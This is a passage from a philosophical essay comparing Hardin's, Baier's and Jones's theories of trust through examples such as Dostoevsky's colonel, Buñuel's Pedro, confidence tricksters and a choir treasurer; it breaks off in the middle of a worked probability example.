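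Few people reason backwards through ten weeks, and the argument fails if either trader thinks the other might be decent. But someone who reasons only one step ahead can still see a reason to cheat in week ten. Hardin illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel looks after a large sum of army money. After each audit he secretly lends it to a merchant, Trifonov, who trades with it and returns it in time for the next audit, with interest and a present. This works until the army suddenly replaces the colonel. He asks for the last 4,500 roubles, and Trifonov replies that he has never received any money from him.

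Trifonov had a good reason to look after the colonel's interests only while the colonel could go on lending to him. Concern for his reputation gave him no reason to repay, because the colonel could hardly complain in public about a loan he had no right to make. Hardin can say that the colonel was right to trust Trifonov while the arrangement lasted and should have stopped when he lost his command. That is sound advice, but Trifonov already had the money by then.

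Affection can still motivate someone when a relationship has no future. Suppose you promise a dying friend that you will take care of her dog. She will never know whether you did, and there is no relationship left to protect. If you keep the promise because you cared about her, her interests still count with you. Hardin's broader account covers this case because it allows that B may simply identify with A's welfare, but his narrower wording about wanting the relationship to continue does not. Evan Simpson (not the Simpson who wrote about the slighted passer-by) discusses a Hobbesian argument that it is irrational to be the kind of person who passes up a profitable chance to cheat, even when nobody would find out. He replies that the argument is not decisive, because reasonable trust protects cooperation from the things that seem to make it unstable without enforcement. A friendship would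 be worse, and probably shorter, if both friends were always looking out for the last round.

Hardin's account has more difficulty explaining trust in strangers than trust in friends. When you ask a passer-by the way to the station, you have no past with her and expect no future, and she may not care what you think of her. In *On Being Trusted*, Lars Hertzberg argues that we need no special reason to expect an honest answer. Nobody asks why a stranger gave correct directions, but there must be some explanation if she lies, for instance that she hates tourists or is ashamed to admit that she doesn't know. Hertzberg adds that if we didn't expect honesty by default, we would never ask strangers for directions.

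Hardin accepts that his kind of trust can't regulate our dealings with everyone, since nobody could maintain that many relationships, but he thinks we often manage without it. You may hire a plumber you don't know because a neighbour you trust recommends him, or because a professional body has tested him. Government enforces contracts between people who will meet only once. These arrangements explain much cooperation, but no neighbour or professional body vouches for the passer-by.

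### Other reasons to be trustworthy

Hardin also answers that encapsulated interest was never supposed to be the only ground of trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness* presents it as one of the most important and commonplace reasons for thinking someone trustworthy. In *Internet Capital* he accepts two others as credible. You might trust someone because you know they feel morally bound to keep their agreements, or because you think they are strongly committed to being a reliable person. Hardin adds that neither reason is likely to apply to many relationships, online or off, and that encapsulated interest is far more common.

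This would allow you to trust the passer-by if you took her to be honest on principle. But it also changes Hardin's theory. Pope places encapsulated interest among the accounts on which all trust is the same thing. If Hardin recognises three grounds of trust, however, then trust is the belief that someone is trustworthy, and encapsulated interest is only one of the things that can make this belief true.

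Hardin then has to explain why moral commitment and good character are on the list while habit and fear of the law are not. Otherwise any reason for thinking someone reliable would be enough for trust, and trust would again be just confident reliance. He might say that a trustworthy person's reasons must have something to do with the people who depend on him. Kant's commitment to punctuality had nothing to do with his neighbours, whereas a man committed to keeping his agreements takes account of the people he made them with. This distinction is sensible, but it makes trustworthiness depend on responding to other people's claims, and a person can do that without having any interest in serving their interests.

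It is also hard to tell whether encapsulated interest is far more common. In the trust game, people send money to strangers they will never deal with again, and many of the strangers send some back. Hardin could reply that the senders are only taking a risk. The receivers' behavior is harder for him to explain, because those who return money have no relationship to protect.

In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), the philosopher Philip Pettit suggested a further reason for behaving well. Most people want others to think well of them. If you openly rely on someone when you have no hold over him, you show him and anyone watching that you think he is dependable. If he then lets you down, he will lose your good opinion and theirs. A man who is neither loyal nor virtuous may therefore behave as a loyal or virtuous man would, to keep that esteem.

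Hertzberg describes a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950) that fits this well, although he uses it for another purpose. Pedro, a boy of ten or twelve from a brutal street gang, is living in a reform school. The principal gives him a 50-peso note, sends him on an errand and tells him how important it is not to lose the money. Nothing prevents Pedro from running off with it, and doing so would be in his narrow self-interest, but he takes the errand seriously. Just outside the gates, a member of his old gang attacks him and takes the note, and Pedro is too ashamed to go back. Hertzberg thinks that if the principal had just dropped the money, Pedro might well have pocketed it.

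Pettit's mechanism explains the difference. Pedro could lose the principal's good opinion by stealing a note the principal had handed him, but not by keeping one the principal had dropped without noticing. Because he can want that good opinion without expecting any future benefit from the principal, the desire for esteem also extends Hardin's account to last rounds and to strangers. This desire gives B a reason of B's own to serve A's interests, and A creates that reason by trusting B.

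But esteem can't explain everything that Hardin's account leaves out. It doesn't explain trustworthiness when nobody will ever find out, as when someone finds a wallet on an empty beach. It also works only on people who care what the truster thinks, and Trifonov evidently did not mind what a disgraced colonel thought of him. And it depends on B's taking the reliance as a compliment. If Pedro had realised that the principal was gambling on a boy's wish for approval, the errand would not have shown that the principal thought well of him, and Pedro would have had less to lose.

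### Valuing a relationship for a bad reason

The difficulty so far has been that people can be trustworthy when they have no relationship to protect. Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, argues that people can also want to protect a relationship without being trustworthy. Her example develops the one about the sexist employer who fears legal penalties. Hardin's account correctly implies that this employer isn't trustworthy, because he doesn't want his relationships with the women he employs to continue. If he could easily dismiss them or avoid hiring them, he would.

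McLeod then changes the example. The employer now wants the women to stay, mainly so that he can daydream about having sex with them. To keep them, he has to pay them properly and treat them decently, so he takes many of their interests into account. This seems to make him trustworthy on Hardin's definition, but McLeod thinks he surely isn't, if the women have an interest in more than superficially good treatment.

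Hardin can answer that trust is always about some particular matter. The women can trust the employer to pay them on Friday, because he has a reason to care whether they are content with their pay, but they can't trust him to respect them, because he has no such reason to care about that. McLeod's verdict is about how the employer treats them in general, and Hardin doesn't have to call the employer trustworthy in general.

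This answers the objection as McLeod states it, but it leaves something out. If one of the women discovers why he has been so considerate, she may still be sure of being paid on Friday, at least while he finds her attractive. But it would be strange for her to say that she trusted him about her pay exactly as before and had merely learned not to trust him about something else. Learning his reasons affects how she sees all of his good behaviour, including paying her on time.

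Francesca's suspicion that George will repay her in order to keep an enemy close raises the same problem. If she is right, George wants to stay in touch with her and has his own reason to repay her. Unless Hardin restricts B's reasons for valuing the relationship, he has to agree with Coleman that Francesca trusts George. But if Hardin allowed only friendly reasons, he would come close to Baier, who distinguishes trusting a shopkeeper from relying on his concern for his profits.

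### Is it still a prediction?

The philosopher Lawrence Becker made a broader objection in 1996. He called an account of trust "cognitive" if it treats trust as a belief or expectation about how others will behave, and he thought that such accounts eliminate what they claim to describe. Becker argued that once you know someone's interests and what power you have over him, the word "trust" has nothing left to refer to except this knowledge and power.

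Farrell replies that this is much too simple. You can have power over someone without trusting him, as the man with the gun does. You can also know exactly what someone's interests are and distrust him for that reason. Farrell says we can still tell power and trust apart even where power helps produce trust.

Farrell is right that not all knowledge of a person's interests is trust, but Becker can agree and still say that Hardin's trust is a kind of knowledge, or at least of belief. Someone's trust in the baker would then be a belief about the baker's interests. Hardin accepts this, since he thinks that trust is a belief. So Becker's objection succeeds only if real trust includes something that such a belief lacks.

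Farrell's explanation of the gun case actually helps Becker. If trust is irrelevant when you are certain about someone's interests, more knowledge can leave less room for trust. Hertzberg builds on this thought, claiming that the more a relationship depends on outside reasons for predicting what someone will do, the less it is a relationship of trust. If Pedro had thought the principal was merely calculating advantages and probabilities, he would have felt less obligation to him and might even have wanted to outsmart him. Hertzberg thinks Pedro had something to honour or betray because the principal had so little evidence to go on.

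This fits the scene, but not trust in general. People usually trust an old friend more than a new acquaintance, and the years of evidence don't make a betrayal by the friend any less serious. Continually checking the evidence, or relying on the wrong kind, seems to damage trust more than simply having it. A husband who hires a detective to follow his wife has stopped trusting her, even if every report is reassuring. He could have trusted her on the strength of thirty years of marriage, which may be far better evidence than the detective could supply.

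Hertzberg's point about obligation is harder to answer. He argues that when you recognise that someone trusts you, you accept that something you could do would count as betraying her. He thinks this is more than a fact about how some people feel, because a society in which everyone was indifferent to such things would have no concept of trust. A prediction doesn't have this effect. If someone sends you on an errand only because your behaviour is predictable, you have no additional reason not to disappoint him.

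Hardin can explain part of what happens when a trusted person fails. If a friend sells the vase you left with her, you learn that she valued your friendship less than the price of a vase. You could not learn anything like that from a broken shelf, and it would understandably hurt. But being hurt isn't the same as being wronged. If the baker drops the café without warning because a hotel has offered him more, the café's owner learns that he valued her business less than she thought. On Hardin's account, she was wrong about his interests, and we need a further principle to show that he wronged her.

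The further principle may come from outside a theory of trust. Trifonov lied and kept money that wasn't his, and we can condemn him for that whatever we think trust is. Hardin could therefore say that trust explains why the colonel handed over the money, and that ordinary morality explains why Trifonov should have given it back. That may be enough for someone who wants to explain cooperation, but Hardin would be giving up the idea that betraying someone's trust is a distinct way of wronging them.

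Karen Jones classes Hardin's theory among "risk-assessment views", on which people trust others whenever they think the risk of relying on them is low because the others' self-interest will make them behave. This is partly unfair to Hardin. He doesn't think low risk is enough, or he would have to count the man with the gun and the wife whose husband the law keeps at home as cases of trust. The interest also doesn't have to be selfish or materialist, since a child can count on its mother's love. Woodruff, reviewing the book Hardin wrote with Cook and Levi, nevertheless describes their view of trust as one of "rational, materialist calculations" and doubts that incentives can reach the heart.

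Hardin's theory is better than the view that trust is simply confident reliance, because it restricts what A has to believe about B's reasons. This restriction separates the baker who rings round for bread from the neighbour who clears the drive only for himself, and it explains why some people remain reliable when circumstances change. But A's attitude is still a predictive expectation, since A only has to believe that B has a certain kind of reason and will act on it, not that B ought to.

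Suppose a police detective has paid the same informer for years. She is confident that he wants the arrangement to continue, so he will warn her if she is in danger. She also despises him and doesn't think he owes her anything. One day he sells her name to a gang that pays better, and she is frightened and annoyed, mostly with herself for not offering him more. On Hardin's account, she had trusted him. Most philosophers would say she had only understood him fairly well until the gang offered him more money.

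## Baier: trust as reliance on good will

Annette Baier would say that the detective never trusted her informer. She relied on his wish for more money, which he could have even if he cared nothing about her or hated her. Baier, a moral philosopher from New Zealand who taught at the University of Pittsburgh, held that when you trust someone, you depend on their good will towards you. She gave this account in her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, where she also complained that the great moral philosophers wrote very little about trust.

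### The shop with poisoned food

Baier concludes that we can still rely on people after we have stopped trusting them. Suppose someone poisons some food in your local shop. If you have nowhere else to buy food, you will probably keep going there. You now count on new security guards to deter other poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him check his shelves. You may even become fairly sure that the food is safe. But you no longer trust your fellow customers as you did before it occurred to you that one of them might tamper with the food.

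Baier thinks that when we stop trusting people but still rely on them, we are no longer relying on their good will. People can be dependable for many other reasons. Kant's neighbours depended on his habits, a blackmailer depends on his victim's fear, and a comedian depends on what an audience finds funny. None of these has to involve good will, since people can laugh at a comedian they detest.

Trust often comes mixed with other kinds of reliance. Baier's shopkeeper wants to make money, but he may also want his customers not to come to harm, as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. If so, you can rely on his greed and also trust him a little. Good will in Baier's sense can therefore be minimal, and it need not involve affection. But she differs from Hardin in holding that trust requires it. If a baker finds bread for a café only because he needs its business, the café's owner can rely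 on him, but she trusts him only if she also counts on him to wish her well.

Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. If you fall asleep on a train, you are vulnerable to the passenger opposite because she could take your bag. You accept this vulnerability by not staying awake to guard the bag. She might steal it, but you don't expect her to.

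You can accept vulnerability without deciding to. Baier allows for trust that the truster is unaware of, and for trust that the trusted person doesn't know about or doesn't want. Unlike Coleman's gamblers, you also don't have to be seeking a gain. For trust to be reasonable, she requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds to expect malice or indifference. You can meet the weaker condition with a passenger you know nothing about.

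### Letting someone look after something

Baier argues that we accept such risks because none of us can look after everything we care about. Our health, our children and our reputations all depend on other people, and anyone close enough to take care of them can also damage them. This leads her to a fuller definition, on which A trusts B with C when A lets B take care of C, something A values, and B has some discretion about how to do it.

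A reader for the journal that published the paper objected that a child has no discretion when his mother sends him to post a letter, because he only has to put it in the box. Baier answered that the authorities in Washington sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. If that happens, a mother trusts her child to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge or go too far away looking for another box.

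Good will does not settle what B should do with this freedom. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents trusted him to look after the child, not to decorate the house. Similarly, if you tell a friend your troubles, you trust her to listen and keep them to herself, but usually not to deal with their cause without asking you.

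Baier's best example is set in the stacks of a library. You look round, judge that the few people there are harmless, and go in. You seem to trust them merely to leave you alone, but if one of them shoved you out of the way of some heavy falling books, you would thank her, even if the shove hurt. Now suppose that a stranger seizes you from behind, frightens you badly, and explains with apparent sincerity that she wanted to teach you to be more careful. She also meant well, and her lesson might make you safer in the long run, but you would still be indignant. You had trusted her with your peace and safety there and then, and your long-term safety was none of her business.

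If trust means letting someone look after something, their motive for doing so may seem unimportant. Baier's summary at the end of the paper describes trust as reliance on other people's competence and their willingness to look after, and not harm, what we put in their care. It doesn't mention good will. Someone can be willing in this sense because they are frightened or well paid.

Baier explains why motives matter with an example of an old-fashioned marriage. A husband leaves his children's upbringing to his wife and lets her make the daily decisions. She has mixed feelings about his values, but she has some sympathy with his aims and would lose a great deal if she defied him. Baier thinks he can still trust her. But if he comes to believe that she does her duties only out of fear, he is relying on a threat and no longer trusting her. He would then be wise to take away almost all her discretion,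 because she could use it to raise his daughters to overthrow men like him.

This suggests an argument for good will that doesn't depend on how we use the word "trust". A parent can't list in advance everything a babysitter should do, or check afterwards everything he did. Threats and payments influence only what the parent can specify or observe. For the rest, the parent needs someone who wants the child to be well.

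The same argument counts against Hardin. The baker's interest in keeping a customer gives him a reason to do whatever she would notice and value, but no reason to refuse a cheaper flour she could never detect. Baier says that trust exposes people especially to harm they have not yet noticed and to disguised ill will. A surgeon who deliberately harms a patient may be able to pass it off as an honest mistake, keep her trust, and harm her again. Hardin could reply that cheats usually get caught in the end, but that is more plausible for bakers than for surgeons whose patients are unconscious.

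In her Tanner Lectures of 1991, Baier imagines someone who counts on a friend to remember his birthday because the friend has told his bank to send the same flowers every year. Unless the bank collapses, the flowers will come. Baier thinks nobody could call this trust without irony, since the friend never has to think about the birthday again.

In the lectures, Baier also discusses John Updike's story "Trust Me". A father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, fails to catch him, and pulls the coughing boy out. Harold's mother slaps the father's face. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, and Baier does not find this strange. The mother will leap to her child's defence every time, like a cat or a well-programmed robot, but Baier denies that trust is confidence in a set response. The father wanted his son to share the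 fun but blundered, and incompetence is easier to cure than ill will.

The story is awkward for Baier's account, though. Harold's mother surely has as much good will towards him as his father, and she is much more competent. But she does not readily forgive people or respond to them flexibly. So even if Baier is right about Harold, his parents' good will cannot explain why he trusts only one of them.

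### Infants and contracts

Before Baier, philosophers who discussed trust focused mostly on governments, promises and contracts. She thinks contracts are a poor model for trust in general, and she uses the example of babies to argue this.

A baby depends completely on its parents' good will, and it normally trusts them at least enough to accept the food they offer. A newborn that refused its mother's milk for fear of poison would not live long. Baier infers that some trust must be innate in any species whose young depend on others for their first food. Innate trust helps explain how people come to trust at all, which would seem a miracle if everyone began by distrusting everyone else. If trust comes first and lasts until something destroys it, we need to explain how people learn to distrust.

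A baby's trust does not fit the model of a contract. The parties to a contract must understand its terms and agree to them, and each needs some power to enforce them, but a baby can do none of these things. Baier adds that trust can be unconscious, whereas an unconscious contract hardly makes sense.

Parents don't care for a child in return for later services either. A father who learns that he or his daughter will die within ten years still owes her the same care in the meantime. The two selfish traders who knew that their dealings would end after ten weeks had no reason to cooperate even in the first week. If parents' obligations rested on an exchange, they would weaken in the same way without the prospect of a return, and hardly anyone thinks they do.

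Baier accepts that contracts involve trust. Following David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, she regards promises as an ingenious social invention that lets us trust strangers in a limited matter for a limited time. Like Hardin, she thinks that we normally can't trust people just by choosing to. Contracts make trust possible anyway by stating exactly what each party must do and what happens if they fail. Because the truster is then barely vulnerable, Baier treats trust between contracting parties as a limiting case.

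People with a contract must still trust each other about things it leaves out. When a plumber comes to clear your drains, you count on him not to plant explosives in your basement. No contract forbids this, and if he did it, your complaint would not be breach of contract. People who make promises also need judgement. Baier imagines a friend who has promised to help her move house. He arrives and says he has left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he couldn't break his word. Baier says she would accept no more promises from someone like him.

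Baier thinks philosophers paid so much attention to contracts because the famous ones were mostly men who had few adult dealings with women. They wrote about relations between equals who could choose whom to deal with. Wives, servants and slaves had little power to make binding agreements, although others trusted them daily with their food and children. Baier admits that this history needs more defence than she gives it, but her argument about infants doesn't depend on it.

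It is less clear that infants fit her own account. A nurse might dislike a baby and feed it on time only because she fears losing her job. If the baby is as calm with her as it would be with a loving mother, it seems to trust her, although she has no good will for it to rely on. Baier could say that the baby takes the nurse to have good will, and she does describe infants as ready to impute it to the powerful people around them. That may be true of a child who can tell a warm manner from a cold one, but it is a lot to attribute to a newborn. If a newborn doesn't impute good will, then good will plays no part in its trust.

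### When trust is morally decent

Whether someone trusts is a separate question from whether their trust is a good thing. Baier points out in her Tanner Lectures that the members of a death squad may trust one another with good reason. Decent people would want to destroy that trust. She also thinks that trust within a worthwhile enterprise, such as bringing up children, can help one side exploit the other.

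Baier proposes a test for the moral decency of a trust relationship. Each party relies on something in the other to keep the relationship going. If finding out what the other relies on would tend to weaken that thing, the relationship is morally bad to that extent.

In the old-fashioned marriage, if the wife realises that her husband is counting on her fear of his revenge, normal pride will lead her to look for ways to become less vulnerable to him. If she has been deceiving him and he realises that she is counting on his gullibility, he will become less gullible. By contrast, a husband and wife who rely on each other's love can both know this without loving each other any less. Baier thinks that professional pride and concern for a common good also tend to survive the discovery that someone is relying on them.

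A relationship that fails this test may still involve trust. In Baier's example, the husband who relies partly on his wife's fear and partly on her sympathy does trust her, although Baier thinks something in the marriage is rotten. Passing the test doesn't make trust good either, since the members of the death squad could know everything about one another's motives and carry on. Baier says her test is not the only one.

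The test also depends on how people respond to what they learn. If a wife were so servile that her husband's reliance on her fear did not trouble her, the marriage would pass the test. Baier admits that horrendous forms of trust could pass if people lacked a normal sense of pride. This is a serious weakness, because oppression can damage people's pride. She also makes exceptions. For example, we rely partly on fear of the police to keep our fellow citizens from open crime, and nobody need be offended to learn this.

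Baier also worries that the test examines relationships one pair at a time, although whom you can trust depends on your other relationships, and that it offers little guidance on brief encounters like those in the library. She advises using the test only where some distrust already exists, because healthy trust may not survive inspection. But she recognises that following this advice means gambling that the arrangements people live under are just.

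### The confidence trickster

Baier mentions confidence tricksters as people who exploit the trust of others. The philosopher Richard Holton considered the trickster's own attitude toward his victim. The trickster counts on her kindness, so he relies on her good will, but he does not seem to trust her. If Holton is right, reliance on good will is not sufficient for trust.

Cogley (2012), in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, gives an example based on the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Madoff tells a woman that he has found a wonderful investment and has raised nearly all the money for it. He says the deal will fall through without her contribution, and appeals to her to help him and the other investors. He is relying on her good will. If she turns him down, he may well be disappointed, but it would be absurd for him to complain that she betrayed him.

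Baier's fuller definition excludes this case, because Madoff isn't letting the woman look after anything of his. But it doesn't exclude every trickster. Suppose a smuggler asks a kind fellow passenger to mind a suitcase with drugs hidden in its lining. He values the suitcase, and he leaves her to judge what to do with it if the train is delayed. We might say that he trusts her with it. But if she looks inside and calls the police, she owes him no apology. Baier could reply that their relationship fails her moral test, because he was relying on the passenger's ignorance as well as her kindness. That would explain what is wrong with the relationship without settling whether he trusted her.

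Cogley keeps the good will condition, but thinks that to trust someone you must also believe she owes you her good will. Madoff knows that his victim doesn't owe him this, so on Cogley's account he doesn't trust her. But the account allows a trickster to trust his victims if he sincerely believes that rich people owe him their kindness. This seems right, since he would probably feel betrayed when they refused. Jones instead requires that the trusted person be moved by the thought that the truster is counting on her, but Cogley thinks tricksters can exploit that too.

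The condition works well for friends, couples and parents, which Cogley considers the clearest cases of trust. It also solves the problem of the trickster. But a baby has no beliefs about what anyone owes it, so the condition makes it harder to include infant trust, the kind Baier thought came first.

### Doctors, enemies and former spouses

Other critics argue that trust does not require good will. Suppose a doctor finds one of her patients insufferable. The patient knows this, but he also knows that she treats every patient as carefully as she can because she believes a doctor should. He seems able to trust her completely.

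The traditional picture of medicine encourages this thought. As O'Neill describes it in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), the relationship between doctor and patient is supposed to be professional and disinterested, with the doctor putting aside any thought of gain. (She adds that critics have long objected that doctors' greater knowledge and power give them opportunities to abuse their patients' trust.) But a doctor who is disinterested in this sense may still care about her patients. The doctor who dislikes her patient is a harder case because she acts purely from duty.

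A divorced father may likewise leave his daughter with her mother all summer without worrying, although the mother can't stand him. Baier's fuller definition handles this case quite well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the good-will view, a trustworthy person can act out of good will towards the truster, what the truster has put in her care, or both. The mother loves her daughter, and that is enough for the father to trust her with the girl's health and happiness, though he might not trust her with the girl's opinion of him.

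Trust between enemies is a harder case for Baier's account. Baier herself says that we trust our enemies not to shoot when we put out a white flag, and that British police and burglars once trusted each other not to carry deadly weapons. Holton turned the white flag example into an objection, which Wright (2010) develops in *Trust and Trustworthiness*. The two armies may have no good will towards each other and may even wish each other ill. Wright concludes that trust requires neither good will nor the absence of ill will, and that Holton's own view, on which the truster takes a particular stance towards the trusted, explains the case better.

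Baier's best reply is to ask why the soldiers expect the enemy to hold fire. If they are relying only on his fear of reprisals, we may doubt that they trust him. They may instead think that even someone who wanted to kill them a minute ago will have some regard for people who have surrendered, which might count as minimal good will. But if they think only that he obeys the rules of war, he resembles the doctor who acts from duty.

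Baier could count a sense of duty as a form of good will. In discussing her moral test, she lists professional pride alongside love as something people can openly rely on in each other. She also says a child can be confident of her parents' care because they are proud or want to carry on the family name. Jones originally suggested understanding good will broadly enough to include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling.

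She later changed her mind. In 2012 she wrote that if good will covers all these motives, it becomes "a meaningless catchall that merely reports the presence of some positive motive", which need not even be directed at the truster. But if it means only friendly feeling, the doctor lacks it. So the term seems either too vague or too narrow.

A possible middle way is to say that B has good will when B is responsive to A's needs, or to those of the thing in B's care, for their own sake, whether from affection or from duty. This would include the doctor, because her duty is to her patient and his needs determine what she does. It would exclude Kant and the baker who cares only about his trade. But it gives up the idea that trust depends on another person's kindness, which is much of what "good will" suggests.

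Carolyn McLeod proposed in 2002 that the relevant motive is moral integrity. When you trust a stranger to behave decently, you need only suppose that he is committed to common decency, not that he feels anything for you. Moral integrity fits better than good will in the cases of the doctor, the honourable enemy, and the passer-by who gives correct directions to people she will never see again.

McLeod's appeal to moral integrity works less well for trust among criminals. In *Moral and Amoral Conceptions of Trust, with an Application in Organizational Ethics*, Cohen and Dienhart (2012) mention the television gangster Tony Soprano, who trusts his associate Big Pussy to be loyal to their mafia family, though Big Pussy is collecting evidence for the FBI. They use the example against the view that trusting people is expecting them to do what is right. It is also a problem for McLeod, because a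 man of moral integrity would have gone to the police sooner. Amy Mullin avoids this difficulty by arguing that a trustworthy person is committed to a particular social norm, which need not be a moral one.

A person of integrity may also have principles that conflict with what you want her to look after. If the wife in Baier's example taught her daughters to resist their father because she sincerely believed justice required it, he might admire her integrity, but he would no longer trust her with their upbringing. Integrity can also be the wrong thing to count on in close relationships. If you trust your sister to visit you in hospital, you probably expect her to come because she is fond of you, and you might be hurt to learn that she came entirely on principle.

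### Why a breach of trust wrongs someone

Cohen and Dienhart accept Baier's claim that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, but they argue that her own account fails to explain this. In their view, betraying someone means violating an obligation to them. But in later papers Baier describes trust as confidence, or a judgement, that others will not use their power to do harm. That makes trust a belief about what people will do, and people don't wrong you just by proving your beliefs false. Cohen and Dienhart once bet on the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team, to win the World Series, and the team did not betray anyone by failing to win.

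Baier can reply that good will differs from skill at baseball, because people reasonably resent indifference from someone they trusted. But people usually resent someone only when they think that person owed them something better, and Baier's definition, like Hardin's, doesn't require the truster to think this. This is another reason to add, as Cogley does, that the truster takes herself to be entitled to the other's good will.

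Cohen and Dienhart also consider a more sympathetic reading, on which acting with good will means doing what morality already requires, so failing to do so would be a wrong. They answer that trust can create new obligations. Nobody has a general duty to be at a certain coffee shop, but if you invite a friend to meet you there and she accepts, she ought to turn up. On their own account, to trust someone is to invite her to take on an obligation, which she then has if she accepts.

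This explains betrayal very directly, but it has serious trouble with some cases of trust. The sleeping passenger on the train hasn't invited anyone to do anything. Baier allowed that we can trust people who don't know it or don't want it, and she made the chance to accept or refuse a condition of *proper* trust, not of trust itself. Cohen and Dienhart say that most invitations are implicit, and one of their examples is children's trust in their parents. But it is hard to see how a newborn could invite anything, even implicitly, and parents owe it their care whether or not they have accepted an invitation.

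### Trusting someone, and trusting them with something

Baier's definition makes trust three-place, since A always trusts B with some C. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that the two-place form, "A trusts B", is more fundamental. On his view, we trust people to do particular things because we trust them, and sometimes just because we are trusting. He therefore suggests that the one-place form, "A is trusting", may be more fundamental still.

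Part of his case is linguistic. If you trust your mother, there must be something you would trust her to do, but you can trust a mechanic to fix your brakes without trusting him in general. No list of tasks seems to capture what trusting your mother means, since you wouldn't trust her to do everything and you don't have to rely on her for any particular thing. Distrust doesn't take a three-place form at all, because nobody says "I distrust him to fix the brakes".

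Faulkner also argues that when we trust someone, we take for granted things that we would never think of trusting her to do. Because you trust your parents, you may leave your diary on the desk without it occurring to you that they might read it. If you told your partner that you trusted him not to have an affair, you would show that the possibility had occurred to you. Faulkner cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's remark that a promise not to murder you would hardly be reassuring.

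Faulkner also argues that a trustworthy person may refuse to do what she is trusted to do. Suppose a man trusts a friend to lend him her car for a plan that can only end badly, and she sees what will happen and refuses. Faulkner thinks that she has done the trustworthy thing. If the man simply trusts her, he expects her to do whatever is right, and her refusal is compatible with that. This is a good objection to defining trustworthiness as doing what the truster wants. It is less damaging to Baier, who allows the person trusted to judge how best to look after what is in her care. If the man has entrusted his welfare to his friend, she can look after it by refusing to lend him the car.

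Finally, Faulkner uses Baier's own example of an infant's trust in its mother to argue against the three-place view. He says that trusting someone to do something requires complicated thoughts, such as imagining how one's dependence looks to the other person. An infant can't have these thoughts, but it can simply have confidence in its mother. This argument is persuasive against theories on which the truster expects the trusted person to respond to being counted on. Baier's theory requires less of the truster, and a baby can let its mother feed it without thinking about her point of view, although it is a stretch to say that the baby has put its nutrition in her care.

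The comparison between trust and love, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton, supports a similar conclusion, but it shows only that two-place trust might be basic. Trust also differs from love in that we often trust people for one purpose and not another. Katherine Hawley's account shows how two-place trust could derive from three-place trust. On her view, you trust someone to do something when you rely on them to meet a commitment to do it, and you trust them in general when you rely on them to meet whatever commitments they may have.

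*Trust within Limits* proposes, as a compromise, that the basic form of trust is A trusting B in some domain. You might trust your sister about money without having any particular transaction in mind, and without trusting her about men. This explains why we don't need a list of tasks and why trust in a person usually has limits. The account fits infants less well, because a newborn's trust in its mother doesn't seem to be about anything in particular.

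Baier anticipated much of this difficulty. She concedes that we wouldn't trust some people with anything, and that we don't reach this attitude by considering one valued thing after another. She also grants that her account misses some truth in the thought that we must first trust people before we will trust them *with* anything. She still keeps the three-place form, because people with opposed interests can often trust each other in some respects. The divorced father doesn't trust his former wife in general, and may never again, but he can trust her with their daughter for the summer.

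## Jones: trust as optimism about good will and competence

In "Trust as an Affective Attitude" (1996), Karen Jones, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, keeps Baier's idea that trust concerns another person's good will. But she argues that trusting someone is partly a way of seeing them, and so closer to an emotion than to a belief. For example, a divorced father may be sure that his former wife loves their daughter and takes good care of her, but still spend the summer on edge and think of the swimming pool when nobody answers the phone. On Jones's account, he doesn't fully trust her, even though there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs.

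### Optimism and counting on someone

On Jones's definition, when we trust someone, we are optimistic that her good will and competence extend to the matters in which we deal with her. We also expect her to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her".

Jones includes competence in her definition because, she remarks, people who mean well but can't do anything right deserve our trust almost as little as malicious people do. Some of this competence is moral. You wouldn't trust a friend to be honest about your novel if she thought honesty meant listing every fault. The optimism can also be limited to one area. A patient can be optimistic about how her dentist will treat her teeth and have no view about his driving.

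Jones's second condition is there because people can be kind to you while ignoring what you are counting on them for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* describe another sexist employer, who cares about the women on his staff but thinks they are less intelligent than men. He keeps difficult work away from them because he believes it would frustrate them, though they would welcome it. On Jones's account, they can see that he means well and still not trust him, because he isn't moved by the thought that they are counting on him for a fair share of the interesting work.

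The condition also explains why people sometimes don't want to be trusted. Suppose a woman you met last week gives you her spare key and says she is glad to have found someone to feed her cat. You mind that she is now counting on you, but probably not that she thinks well of you.

A person can be moved by the thought that you are counting on her without always doing what you want. If a friend misses your concert because her father is in hospital, you can go on trusting her. But Cogley quotes Jones as saying that you wouldn't trust her if you knew she would always take your concerts into account and always find something more important to do, because she would seem unwilling to give your reliance enough weight.

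Jones sees distrust as pessimism about someone's good will and competence. She adds that between trust and distrust "lies a neutral space" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, you may well neither trust nor distrust a colleague in another department whom you have never needed for anything.

### Seeing someone in a good light

Jones calls trust affective because she thinks it works on our attention as emotions do. If you are furious with your mother, you dwell on whatever justifies your anger, and you can't see the rest until you calm down. Trust has the opposite slant. Jones says it "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another", and she gives the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who trusts Iago and so misses signs of danger that are obvious to everyone in the audience. (Distrust can do the same. Once Othello suspects his wife, a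 lost handkerchief looks to him like proof of adultery.)

Suppose that £900 has vanished from a choir's cash box and that some of the singers suspect the treasurer, Nora. Her friend Ruth trusts her. The choir calls in an auditor who has never met Nora, and Ruth tells him everything she knows, including that Nora has handled the money for ten years without losing a penny. Because of this record, he starts with odds of only 1 to 8 that she took it. He then hears that someone saw her leaving the hall late that night, which he considers three times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent. He also hears that she has just bought an expensive bicycle, which he considers twice as likely if she is guilty. If the two clues are independent, he can multiply:

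1/8 × 3 × 2 = 6/8

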